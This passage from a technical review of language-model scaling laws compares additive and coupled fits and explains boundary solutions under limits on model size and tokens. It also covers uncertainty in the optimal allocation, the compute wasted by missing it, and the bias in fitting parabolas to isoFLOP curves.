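On Farseer, a public grid of 404 runs, the additive fit had α = 0.27 and β = 0.24, while the coupled fit had α = 0.32 and β = 0.39. The best N therefore grows as about C^0.47 under the additive fit and C^0.55 under the coupled fit. To check which was right, Videau and colleagues used neighbouring runs to estimate the gains from parameters and tokens without either formula, then looked for the points where the two gains were equal. At those points, the ratio of tokens to parameters fell as C^−0.14 or C^−0.15, depending on the estimation method. This is closer to the coupled law's exponent of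 −0.11 than to the additive law's +0.03.

At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled law and the direct estimates give 20 to 40. Neither is a safe recommendation, because this budget is almost 5,000 times the largest in the main grid, although Videau and colleagues describe it as one order of magnitude beyond the data. The coupling also varies between datasets. The fitted k, which would be 1 if there were no coupling, was 0.31 to 0.45 on the two large grids of general text and 0.77 to 0.90 on code and on the original Chinchilla runs.

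Videau and colleagues considered adding a product term to the Chinchilla formula instead, but rejected it. For parameters and tokens to reinforce each other, the term's coefficient must be negative, and the formula then predicts that very large models trained on little text get worse as they grow. The interaction fit for IFEval has the same defect.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, deal with text that runs out. They distinguish the tokens a model processes, D, from the distinct tokens available, here called U, because a model may read the same text several times. Their law is

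L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and h/(1 + h) keeps the prediction between E and L₀. Because h/(1 + h) rises with h, this cap has no effect on the best split. The third term does. It represents overfitting, and it grows with model size. For a fixed U, the best split satisfies

αa/N^α = βb/D^β + γcN^γ/U^δ.

The benefit of more parameters now has to make up for the extra overfitting as well as the lost tokens, so the best model is smaller than under the additive law. The equation has only one solution, which has no simple formula but is easy to find numerically. When distinct text is plentiful, the last term vanishes and the solution is the same as under the additive law.

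Bryant and Liu divide a fixed amount of money between data and compute in an example that uses invented overfitting constants. If data is free, the best model has 5.2 billion parameters and is trained once on 320 billion tokens. At a price meant to represent licensed text, the best model has 1.2 billion parameters and is trained about 80 times on the same 6.3 billion tokens. This shift may matter for skills such as mathematics, where good text is scarce, although the law predicts loss only on text like the training data.

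### The best attainable skill at each budget

Putting N\* and D\* back into the fit gives the highest skill it predicts for each budget, which is the curve a forecaster needs. For the additive law it is

lowest loss = E + M × K^(−αβ/(α+β)), where M = A × G^(−α) × (1 + α/β).

For the invented skill X, with E set to zero, the lowest loss falls from 0.63 at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to 0.48 at 6 × 10²² and 0.36 at 6 × 10²³. For skill Y, it falls from 0.66 to 0.50 to 0.38 at the same budgets. The exponent is 0.12 for both, so two skills can improve at the same rate even when their best models are very different.

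Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, use this result to explain the laws that depend only on total compute. They fitted additive laws to −log(pass@k) on mathematics problems and proved that these laws reduce to a power law in C when every budget is split optimally. If a developer keeps tokens per parameter fixed, the exponent eventually falls to half the smaller of α and β, which is 0.10 for skills X and Y. All the constants depend on k, so the best allocation can too.

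Even with the proof, a curve of skill against compute may not show the best skill attainable at each level of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues used saved checkpoints of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens each. By the end of training, the models had been trained on between about 25 and over 20,000 tokens per parameter, so most cannot have been near an optimum.

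In their fits to the GSM8K problems with few attempts, E was about 2 in the compute-only law and 3.87 in the law with N and D. The values would have matched if both had described the best attainable performance. Taken literally, they cap the success rate at about 14% and 2%, at any amount of compute. Later models solve most of these problems, so E is not a reliable ceiling when it is fitted to models that could barely do the task. Videau and colleagues have a related difficulty with loss. Switching to the coupled law lowered E from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer, because none of the runs was large enough to distinguish a slow decline from a floor.

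For the interaction fit, the highest skill at each budget is

a + (b₀ − b₁)²/(4b₂) + (b₀ + b₁)ℓ/2 + b₂ℓ²/4.

The intercept has no effect on the split, but it sets the height of the curve, so a forecaster has to decide whose training recipe to assume. With the IFEval slopes, going from 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs raises the best instruction-following skill by 0.56 units, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 0.97. The gains accelerate because b₂ is positive, and the formula puts no ceiling on the skill, although the S-shaped conversion to a benchmark score keeps the score below 100%.

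The best attainable skill can be far above a forecast that assumes the loss optimum. At 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, the 20-token rule gives a model with 11.5 billion parameters trained on 231 billion tokens, and the IFEval fit predicts that its skill is 0.88 units below the best attainable. That gap is nearly as large as the gain the fit predicts from ten times the compute. But it is probably exaggerated, because 231 billion tokens is below the threshold under which the same fit predicts that larger models follow instructions worse.

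## Keeping the solution within the range of observed models

The formulas for the best pair assume that a fit holds for every model size N and token count D, including combinations nobody has trained. Fits to leaderboard scores often have their optimum far from any real model. With the coefficients that Cai and colleagues estimated, a budget of 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs gives these optima if N and D can take any value:

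| Skill | Best N | Best D |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 billion | 1.26 trillion |
| Mathematics | 1.1 million | 590 trillion |
| Logic and language | 31 trillion | 21 million |
| Common sense | no maximum | no maximum |

Only the first row describes a model someone might plausibly train. The mathematics model is about 60 times smaller than the smallest model the researchers allow, and it is trained on about 40 times as many tokens as their largest token count. For common sense, the interaction slope b₂ is negative, so the predicted skill keeps rising as the model grows and its training text shrinks. The fit predicts that a model with 668 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens will score 3.9 units higher than one with 4.45 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens.

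The absurd optima arise because the fitted curve bends only slightly. For mathematics, b₂ is 0.026, so at a fixed budget the predicted skill is almost a straight line in log N across realistic model sizes. Predicted skill rises as models get smaller, and it peaks where the slight bend cancels that slope, outside the realistic range. The data don't show whether skill follows the curve that far.

### From four limits to one interval

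Maia Polo and colleagues prevent such answers by setting a lower and an upper limit on both N and D. On a fixed budget, each limit on D is also a limit on N, because D = C/(6N). A model that is too small would need more than the maximum number of tokens to use up the budget, and one that is too large would leave compute for fewer than the minimum. The allowed sizes are therefore

max(N_min, C/(6D_max)) ≤ N ≤ min(N_max, C/(6D_min)).

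In the notation of the previous section, with u for log N and ℓ for log(C/6), this becomes

max(log N_min, ℓ − log D_max) ≤ u ≤ min(log N_max, ℓ − log D_min).

The four limits reduce to one interval, so the developer only has to find the highest point of a parabola on that interval. If b₂ is positive and the vertex lies inside the interval, the highest point is the vertex (an interior solution). Otherwise, it is at one of the two ends (a boundary solution), and the developer can find out which by computing the skill at both, whatever the sign of b₂.

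Cai and colleagues' table covers models with 0.07 to 180 billion parameters, trained on 0.15 to 15 trillion tokens. With N in billions of parameters and D in trillions of tokens, a budget of 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs requires N × D = 0.668. Training on 15 trillion tokens would require a model of 0.045 billion parameters, which is below the table's minimum, so the interval of allowed model sizes starts at 0.07 billion. It ends at 4.45 billion, the size that matches the minimum of 0.15 trillion tokens. The vertex for instruction following, 0.53 billion, is within this interval. The vertex for mathematics is far below it, so the answer for mathematics is the lower end, 0.07 billion parameters trained on 9.54 trillion tokens.

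Some budgets have no solution within these limits. The smallest possible budget is 6 × N_min × D_min, or 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the largest is 6 × N_max × D_max, or 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Meta's Llama 3 405B used more than twice that maximum. A forecaster interested in budgets of that size has to raise the limits, which means trusting the fit beyond the range they were meant to enforce.

### Quantiles and fixed caps

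Maia Polo and colleagues set their limits at quantiles of the training data. With limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, for example, the range for N would exclude a tenth of the observed models. Cai and colleagues describe the same method but say they used caps of 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for their table.

A cap at the largest observed value can depend on a single model. The list published with Sloth includes Falcon-180B, which is probably the reason for the cap of 180 billion. With the same estimated slopes but a cap of 72 billion, as in Sloth, the recommended model for common sense at 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs would have 72 billion parameters and 0.59 trillion tokens, instead of 180 billion and 0.24 trillion.

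Quantiles are less sensitive than the maximum to a single extreme model, but fine-tuned copies of a model still count as separate observations. If enough copies, such as the many versions of Llama 3, share the largest token count, even the 90th percentile equals the maximum.

A developer may also face limits unrelated to the fit, such as the memory of the machines that will run the model or the amount of suitable text. Suppose only 2 trillion tokens are available and they cannot be repeated. At 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the model then needs at least 0.33 billion parameters, and according to the fit, that minimum is the best size for mathematics. This boundary solution is a proper answer because the limit is part of the developer's situation. The same reasoning does not justify a solution at a limit that only marks the end of the range of observed models.

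### The two published tables

The tables below give N in billions and D in trillions, with interior solutions in bold. The first is from Maia Polo and colleagues.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.93, 0.18 | 0.16, 1.04 | 0.16, 1.04 |
| 5.8 × 10²¹ | 5.36, 0.18 | 0.16, 6.02 | **0.30, 3.24** |
| 3.3 × 10²² | 30.98, 0.18 | 0.37, 15 | **0.72, 7.78** |
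| 1.9 × 10²³ | 72, 0.45 | 2.15, 15 | 2.15, 15 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 72, 2.59 | 12.44, 15 | 12.44, 15 |
| 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 72, 15 | 72, 15 | 72, 15 |

The second is from Cai and colleagues, whose entries for common sense and for logic and language are identical at every budget.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Mathematics | Instruction following | Common sense, and logic and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.07, 0.15 |
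| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.07, 0.60 | **0.13, 0.32** | 0.28, 0.15 |
| 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.07, 2.39 | **0.26, 0.63** | 1.12, 0.15 |
| 4.0 × 10²¹ | 0.07, 9.54 | **0.53, 1.27** | 4.45, 0.15 |
| 1.6 × 10²² | 0.18, 15 | **1.06, 2.52** | 17.77, 0.15 |
| 6.4 × 10²² | 0.71, 15 | **2.10, 5.05** | 70.92, 0.15 |
| 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.83, 15 | **4.22, 10.06** | 180, 0.24 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 11.30, 15 | 11.30, 15 | 180, 0.94 |
| 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 45.10, 15 | 45.10, 15 | 180, 3.76 |
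| 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 180, 15 | 180, 15 | 180, 15 |

Only 2 of the 18 entries in the first table and 6 of the 40 in the second are interior, and all eight are for instruction following. The other 50 each sit on at least one limit.

At the largest budget in each table, only one pair passes all four limits (72 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens in the first table, and 180 billion with 15 trillion in the second), so every skill gets the same recommendation regardless of benchmark scores. The smallest budget in the second table also has only one feasible pair. The agreement in the bottom rows comes from the limits, so it isn't evidence that skills stop competing for resources at large scale.

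Anyone who knew the four limits and the preferred direction could fill in the boundary columns without seeing a benchmark score. In the first table, reasoning has the largest allowed model at every budget, and knowledge has the smallest. In the second, mathematics always has the smallest allowed model, and common sense and logic and language have the largest.

This also explains the odd way the recommendations grow. Over the four smallest budgets, the best model for mathematics stays at 0.07 billion parameters, and all the extra compute goes into tokens. Once the token count D reaches 15 trillion, all the extra compute goes into parameters. The recommendation first follows the lower limit on parameters and then the upper limit on tokens, so the table can show this pattern even if no skill scales this way.

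The number of interior entries partly depends on which budgets the researchers chose to list. With r for the best ratio N/D, the vertex lies inside the limits when C/6 is between

max(N_min²/r, r × D_min²) and min(N_max²/r, r × D_max²).

For instruction following, the solution is interior at budgets from about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 5.7 × 10²³ FLOPs in the second table, and from about 1.7 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²³ in the first. Adding budgets in those ranges would add interior entries for this skill. Adding budgets at any level would not produce interior entries for the other three skills in the second table.

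### Direction without distance

Cai and colleagues describe an optimum at one of the limits as a boundary solution within the supported data range. They conclude that mathematics is more token-heavy, while common sense and logic and language are parameter-heavy. Their fit supports these conclusions about direction, but the specific parameter and token counts are of little use to a developer.

The recommendation of 0.07 billion parameters and 9.54 trillion tokens for mathematics illustrates this. It amounts to about 136,000 tokens per parameter, 20 times the median that Huang and colleagues found among published models below 1 billion parameters. Changing only the minimum model size, with the same coefficients and budget, gives these results:

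| Minimum N | Best N and D for mathematics | Tokens per parameter | Best N and D for instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 billion | 0.045 billion, 15 trillion | 337,000 | 0.53 billion, 1.26 trillion |
| 0.07 billion | 0.07 billion, 9.54 trillion | 136,000 | 0.53 billion, 1.26 trillion |
| 0.16 billion | 0.16 billion, 4.17 trillion | 26,000 | 0.53 billion, 1.26 trillion |
| 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion, 1.34 trillion | 2,700 | 0.53 billion, 1.26 trillion |

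As the minimum model size is lowered, the recommended model for mathematics shrinks with it until training reaches the cap on tokens, while the recommendation for instruction following stays the same. With a minimum of 0.5 billion parameters, the best model would appear to be nearly the same for both skills. Rerunning the calculation with different limits takes seconds and shows which recommendations come from the fit rather than from the limits.

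The fit also indicates how strong the preference is at the boundary, which neither table shows. Moving one step back from the boundary, by doubling N and halving D, lowers predicted mathematics skill by 0.16 units. For the two skills at the opposite boundary, the equivalent step is to halve N and double D, which lowers predicted common sense by 0.39 units but logic and language by only 0.13. These two skills have identical entries in the tables, even though the preference is three times as strong for common sense.

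Even the direction can be doubtful when the boundary point is in a range with little information. The mathematics skill is anchored to MATH Level 5, and Delphi models of this scale scored close to zero even on the much easier GSM8K. So at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, MATH Level 5 scores probably provide very little evidence about whether tokens or parameters help more. The slopes must come mainly from larger models, and the fit assumes they also apply to a model of 70 million parameters.

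The limits can also make it impossible to tell whether a skill favours a larger model than the loss optimum. At 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the 20-token rule puts the loss optimum at 5.8 billion parameters and 0.12 trillion tokens, which is below the minimum for D. The largest allowed model has 34 tokens per parameter, so no skill could have come out as parameter-heavy relative to that optimum. The limits have the same effect at six of the ten budgets in the second table and four of the six in the first.

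### Separate limits and joint coverage

Separate limits on N and D can allow a combination unlike that of any trained model. For example, if some developers trained very small models on little text and others trained large models on 15 trillion tokens, a very small model trained on 15 trillion tokens would satisfy both limits. Statisticians call this hidden extrapolation because each value is within its own observed range.

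A developer has to look at the observed pairs to rule this out. The model lists in the two papers omit token counts, so readers can't tell from them whether the recommended pairs are close to observed ones. Cai and colleagues have published their code and data, which readers can use as a starting point for checking.

One check uses the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around all the observed points. Take five invented models with the same separate limits as the second table:

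- 0.07 billion parameters and 0.3 trillion tokens
- 1.5 billion and 0.15 trillion
- 8 billion and 15 trillion
- 70 billion and 15 trillion
- 180 billion and 3.5 trillion

Four of the published recommendations compare with these models as follows.

| Recommended N and D | Within separate limits | Within convex hull | Nearest observed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 billion, 9.54 trillion (mathematics) | yes | no | same size, 32 times fewer tokens |
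| 0.53 billion, 1.27 trillion (instruction following) | yes | yes | 2.8 times larger, 8.5 times fewer tokens |
| 4.45 billion, 0.15 trillion (common sense) | yes | no | 3 times smaller, same tokens |
| 180 billion, 15 trillion (all skills) | yes | no | 2.6 times smaller, same tokens |

Restricting the optimisation to the hull changes only the endpoints of the calculation. On logarithmic axes, all the pairs with the same budget lie on a straight line, which crosses a convex shape in a single interval. In this example, the allowed sizes at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs shrink from 0.07–4.45 billion parameters to 0.47–2.9 billion. The best model for mathematics now has 0.47 billion parameters and 1.43 trillion training tokens, or about 3,100 tokens per parameter instead of 136,000. The solution for instruction following does not change.

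The hull can still contain large gaps. In the table, the recommendation for instruction following is inside the hull but further from any observed model than the one for common sense, which is outside. It helps to also measure the distance from each recommendation to the nearest few models, in factors of N and D. A recommendation just outside the hull with three close neighbours may be better supported than one inside it with a single distant neighbour.

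Neither check considers which models determine which slope. In Sloth, for example, a family with a single token count adds points to the hull without helping to determine the token slope b₁. For a fit that is linear in its coefficients, a statistic called leverage takes this into account:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Here x lists the candidate's inputs (its family, log N, log D and their product), and each row of X lists the same inputs for one observed model. If a candidate has higher leverage than every observed model, the data barely constrain predictions for its combination of inputs. For Sloth, this would be an approximation because it treats the skills as known, whereas Sloth estimates them from the benchmarks.

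These checks only identify recommendations that depend on the shape of the formula; they don't show that a prediction is correct. The remedy for such recommendations is to train a few models near the recommended point.

### Clipping, discarding and checking in training grids

A purpose-built grid mostly avoids the joint coverage problem because its designer chooses which pairs of model size and token count to train at each compute budget. But the minimum of a fitted parabola can still fall outside the range of model sizes trained, and researchers handle this in different ways.

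In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on text and images. They kept a compute budget only if at least three of the sizes covered it. For each remaining budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and, if its minimum fell outside the observed sizes, replaced it with the nearest limit of the observed range.

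Clipping gives a sensible size for a single budget, but it can distort the estimate of how fast the best model size N grows with compute C. Suppose N grows as C^0.5, reaching 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters at five budgets, each ten times the last. If the largest trained model has 3 billion parameters, clipping reduces the last two values to 3 billion, and a power law fitted to the five points has an exponent of 0.39. Clipping at the small end also lowers the exponent, because it raises the smallest values. Wu and colleagues compare their exponents with those from the lower envelope of the training curves, but that method is limited to the same six sizes.

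Other researchers discard such results, as *Know, then Draw* did with some of its budgets and Roberts and colleagues did with SWE-bench. This avoids inventing a number, but it can remove the tasks with the most extreme optima. The optimum for SWE-bench lay at more tokens than the grid covered, so leaving it out probably made code look less token-heavy on average. Recording the result as a bound, such as "the best model has at most 40 million parameters", would be more informative. Regression methods for censored data can use such bounds when estimating a trend.

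In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five Romanian language models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same 131 billion tokens, and used intermediate checkpoints to build isoFLOP curves at 20 compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Rotaru confirmed that all 20 curves had their minimum between the smallest and largest model sizes. The best parameter count, N, grew with compute, C, as C^0.423.

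A minimum within the range of observed model sizes can still rest on too few models to check the fit. By C = 6ND, the smallest model finished training at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the second smallest at about 4.6 × 10²⁰. Only the three largest models therefore have checkpoints at the top of this range of budgets, although Rotaru describes it as the range where all five runs overlap. A parabola passes through any three points exactly, so the fit there leaves no error by which to judge it.

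Rotaru warns against extending the exponent to the full training budgets of the two largest models, 2.6 × 10²¹ and 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The optima at the highest budgets already fall below the fitted power law. This could mean that the exponent changes with scale, or that checkpoints taken before the final learning-rate decay give misleading losses. The study's results don't show which explanation is correct.

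### Reporting an optimum

Researchers who publish a recommended allocation should say whether it lies strictly within the limits on the solution and, if not, which limit determined it. They should also report the limits, how they chose them, and how many observed models are close to each. The unrestricted optimum is also worth reporting, because an optimum just past a limit is a very different finding from one that is 60 times smaller than any model in the data.

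Readers also need the N and D of each of the nearest observed models, and the recommendation that results from moving the limits. With the fitted coefficients and their units, they can repeat the calculation using their own limits.

For mathematics at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a fair report would read: "The fit predicts better performance with more tokens and fewer parameters throughout the allowed range, so the minimum model size of 0.07 billion parameters determines the recommended pair. The unrestricted optimum is 1.1 million parameters and 590 trillion tokens." For instruction following, it could read: "The best pair is 0.53 billion parameters and 1.27 trillion tokens. This is an interior solution, and halving the minimum model size does not change it."

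## How uncertain the optimum is and what a wrong one costs

The allocation tables in the previous section give single values of N and D, without an error range. An error range would show how precisely the data locate the best pair, but not how much skill the model would lose if the developer chose a different pair. That loss can be small even when the best pair is uncertain.

### From standard errors to a range of allocations

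In the interaction fit, moving a small share of a fixed budget from tokens to parameters changes the skill at the rate

(b₀ − b₁) + b₂ log(D/N),

with N in billions and D in trillions. At 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens the logarithm is zero, so the sign of b₀ − b₁ decides whether more parameters or more tokens would help.

For logic and language, the skill anchored to BBH, the slopes from Cai and colleagues give b₀ − b₁ = 0.656 − 0.445 = 0.211. If the errors in the two slopes are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.107² + 0.154²) = 0.188. The estimate is therefore 1.1 standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval of −0.16 to 0.58. At 20 tokens per parameter, near the loss optimum, the rate is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.27. The data are weak evidence that this skill is parameter-heavy. The direction is much clearer for common sense, where b₀ − b₁ is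 4.6 standard errors above zero, and for mathematics, where it is 3.4 below.

For instruction following, b₀ − b₁ is −0.134 with a standard error of 0.104. The best number of tokens per parameter is 1,000 × exp(−(b₀ − b₁)/b₂), or about 2,400. If b₂ is treated as known, changing b₀ − b₁ by one standard error in either direction moves the optimum to about 1,200 or 4,700. Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio of two uncertain numbers, also allows for the error in b₂ and gives a 95% interval of about 630 to 13,600 tokens per parameter.

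All these ranges assume independent errors, which is unlikely to be exactly right. For BBH, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in b₀ and b₁ would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.137, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 0.227. The negative case seems more likely if N and D tend to rise together in the data, because their effects are then hard to separate. Independence also depends on the units. Measuring D in billions instead of trillions subtracts 6.9 × b₂ from b₀, so errors that were independent become correlated.

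Cai and colleagues derive the full covariance matrix of the estimates and explain how to compute it, but their table of slopes gives only the standard errors. Anyone who needs a proper interval would have to rerun their published code.

### Simulating the optimum

With the covariance matrix, a developer can draw many sets of slopes from a normal distribution centred on the estimates and solve for the best pair for each set. Cai and colleagues already draw slopes this way to make prediction intervals for benchmark scores, so the only new step is solving for the best pair. Simulation also works for draws in which b₂ is negative and the best split moves to one end of the allowed range.

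Even without the covariances, independent draws give a rough picture. At 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where the limits allow 0.07 to 4.45 billion parameters, the optimum falls in these places:

| Skill | Smallest allowed model | In between | Largest allowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| Instruction following | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Common sense | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
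| Logic and language | 9% | 20% | 71% |

The published recommendations for common sense and for logic and language are the same at this budget, but the one for common sense is far more certain.

A bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Several hundred times, the developer resamples the data with replacement, refits the formula and solves for the optimum again. For leaderboard data, it makes sense to resample whole model families and keep fine-tuned models with their base model. For a training grid, the developer can resample the runs within each budget and repeat every step through to the extrapolated model size.

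None of these methods corrects a fit whose assumptions are wrong. Cai and colleagues checked their standard errors on synthetic data, and the 95% intervals contained the true slopes in 91% to 100% of trials. But they generated the model features independently of the family intercepts, so the test left out the problem of newer families having both more tokens and better recipes. Each synthetic family was also equally likely to have any number of models from one to eight, while most of the real families have only one.

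Such a bias could easily exceed the standard errors. In the section on published models, the rough calculation for mathematics gave a bias of 0.27 in the token slope. If the token slope for instruction following were too high by the same amount, the best ratio would be about 410 tokens per parameter instead of 2,400.

### What a miss costs

Near an interior optimum, the interaction fit gives a simple formula for the cost of a wrong model size:

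skill lost = b₂ × (log of the factor by which N is wrong)².

For instruction following, a model twice or half the best size loses 0.154 × 0.48 = 0.07 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of the differences between families. A model ten times too large or too small loses 0.82 units. The second figure is less reliable because, at 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, a model ten times too large would train on only 0.25 trillion tokens, and with so few tokens the fit implausibly predicts that adding parameters makes the model worse.

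Doubling N halves D, so it divides tokens per parameter by four. The range of 1,200 to 4,700 tokens per parameter therefore corresponds to an error in N of only a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which makes the result about 0.02 units worse. Even the bias just described would make it only about 0.12 units worse. A developer who wants a model that follows instructions can accept a lot of uncertainty about the exact ratio.

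A flatter curve can increase the skill lost to estimation error. An error of e in b₀ − b₁ shifts the estimated best log N by e/(2b₂) and reduces skill by e²/(4b₂). Halving b₂ halves the skill lost for a given miss in log N, but it also doubles the miss. Because the loss grows with the square of the miss, the total loss doubles. The limits on N and D eventually cap this loss.

Czech and colleagues measure the cost of a miss in compute. Their deadweight compute loss is the budget minus the smaller budget that would have reached the same loss with the best split. They borrow the name from economics, where a deadweight loss is the value lost when a price is distorted. Under the Chinchilla formula, the share of the budget wasted is approximately

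1 − exp(−½(α + β)w²),

where w is the natural log of the factor by which N is wrong. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and b₂ for instruction following, this gives:

| Error in N | Instruction-following skill lost | Extra validation loss at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | Compute wasted, by validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 2 times | 0.07 | 0.011 | 16% |
| 3 times | 0.19 | 0.028 | 34% |
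| 10 times | 0.82 | 0.13 | 82% |

The same measure can be used for a specific skill. At 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, an instruction-following model twice the optimal size performs only as well as the best model trained with about 20% less compute.

Small errors in model size waste little compute on either scale. The 30% difference in best model size that Roberts and colleagues found between validation sets would waste about 2% of the budget if the skill's answer loss had the same exponents as the Chinchilla law. But the invented skill in the first section has a best size of 18 billion parameters, so using the loss optimum of 7 billion would waste over a quarter of the budget.

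A small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a large waste of compute. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that training every model on 20 tokens per parameter stays within 1% of the best fitted loss from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Over that range, the best model grows from about 2.5 million to 700 million parameters, so by C = 6ND the best ratio falls from about 80 tokens per parameter to 3.4. The fixed rule is reasonable and convenient for comparing small models. But under the corrected Chinchilla law, a loss 1% above the best would mean wasting 28% of the compute at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 72% at the budget of Llama 3 405B, because most of the loss is irreducible.

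### Why fitted parabolas miss the optimum

The usual way to estimate the optimum from a training grid is to fit a parabola to each isoFLOP curve. Czech and colleagues show that this can give the wrong optimum even when the data has no noise.

The parabola's lowest point is exactly right if the Chinchilla exponents α and β are equal and the grid is centred on the optimum. If the exponents differ, the loss curve is steeper on one side. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its lowest point in the wrong place.

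The size of this shift depends on the exponents and the width of the grid, but not on the budget. Every estimated optimum is therefore wrong by the same factor, while the estimated growth rate is correct. Czech and colleagues simulated five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with 15 models at each, and extrapolated to 10²⁴. The error in the recommended number of tokens was:

| Range of sizes around the optimum | Original Chinchilla exponents (0.34 and 0.28) | Very unequal exponents (0.465 and 0.155) |
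|---|---|---|
| Half to double | 0.3% too few | 1.7% too few |
| One sixteenth to 16 times | 5.1% too few | 23% too few |

Researchers have to choose the model sizes before they know where the optimum is, so the grid can be off-centre, which causes a second error. A real isoFLOP curve bends more sharply away from its lowest point than a parabola does, so an off-centre grid shifts the fitted optimum towards the grid's centre. This error is worst when the grid is narrow, unlike the error from unequal exponents, which is worst when the grid is wide.

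The growth rate is still correct if the grid is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, but if the offset changes with the budget, the growth rate is wrong too, and the error increases the further the developer extrapolates. In simulations that combined unequal exponents with an off-centre grid, the error reached almost 35%. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, though they judged this by eye.

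### The cost for Llama 3

To estimate the cost in a real case, Czech and colleagues extracted the points from Meta's published isoFLOP plot. They fitted parabolas to these points and found that the best D grows as C^0.537, close to the 0.538 needed to reproduce Meta's published token count. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula directly to the same points.

At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the optimal token count from the parabolas was about 60% higher than the one from the direct fit. If the direct fit is right, training on the higher count wastes 6.5% of the budget, which Czech and colleagues value at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. If the parabolas' count was close to Meta's 16.55 trillion tokens, the direct fit's optimum would have been roughly 10 trillion tokens and a model of about 610 billion parameters.

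The estimate of $1.4 million for the wasted 6.5% of the run looks too low. Czech and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100 chips cost $2 an hour and run at half their peak speed. At that price, $1.4 million would be enough only if each chip performed about 980 trillion operations per second, which is roughly its full peak speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, the waste would cost about $2.8 million.

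The 6.5% measures the disagreement between two fits, assuming one of them is right. Nobody trained the larger model to see whether it would have been better. Czech and colleagues acknowledge that they take the Chinchilla formula as correct, but Videau and colleagues found that this formula extrapolated badly on one large grid.

The imperfect parabola is not the main cause of the waste in this case either, and the choice of runs matters at least as much as the choice of formula. When Czech and colleagues simulated a grid from the Llama 3 fit, with almost equal exponents and a centre that drifted to three times the optimum, the waste was only 0.2%. In the real data, nearly all the waste disappeared when they removed points far to one side of the minimum and budgets whose curves hardly bent. For the Chinchilla data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's own budget, the same filtering reduced the waste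 from 37.9% to 12.5%.

The simulated waste was higher for two models whose exponents are further apart, at 8.0% for an audio and text model and 10.1% for a multimodal mixture-of-experts model.

### Fitting the whole surface

As a remedy, Czech and colleagues propose fitting the Chinchilla formula to all the runs at once, using a more reliable search. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. That leaves only two parameters to search over instead of five. They try a 32-by-32 grid of exponent pairs and refine the best one. They call the method variable projection with non-negative least squares, or VPNLS.

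The five-number search is difficult because the error is far more sensitive to small changes in an exponent than to small changes in A or B. In one example, this sensitivity varied by a factor of 3.5 × 10¹¹ between directions in the full search, but by a factor of only 11 in the reduced one.

Czech and colleagues compared the methods on noisy simulated data with very unequal exponents and a drifting grid, with 9,216 fits per method. The worst error in the growth rate of the best N was 716% for parabolas, 296% for a direct fit from a single random starting point, 44% for the original Chinchilla procedure with many starting points, and 34% for VPNLS. The worst case matters because a developer usually runs such a study only once. Even with equal exponents and a perfectly centred grid, where parabolas have no bias, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the other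 two main methods.

Researchers still use parabolas. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a study of models trained on images and text, fits one at each compute budget and adds a second estimate from the lower envelope of the training curves, as Wu and colleagues did.

The remedy is less certain for skills, because Roberts and colleagues got a poor fit from such a formula, which they blamed partly on noise. Parabolas have higher variance, so noise alone is a poor reason to prefer them, and VPNLS is worth trying on such data. But if the formula has the wrong shape for the skill, VPNLS will only find that formula's best fit. Fitting the data both ways would show how much the recommended size depends on the method.

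### A grid centred on the wrong optimum

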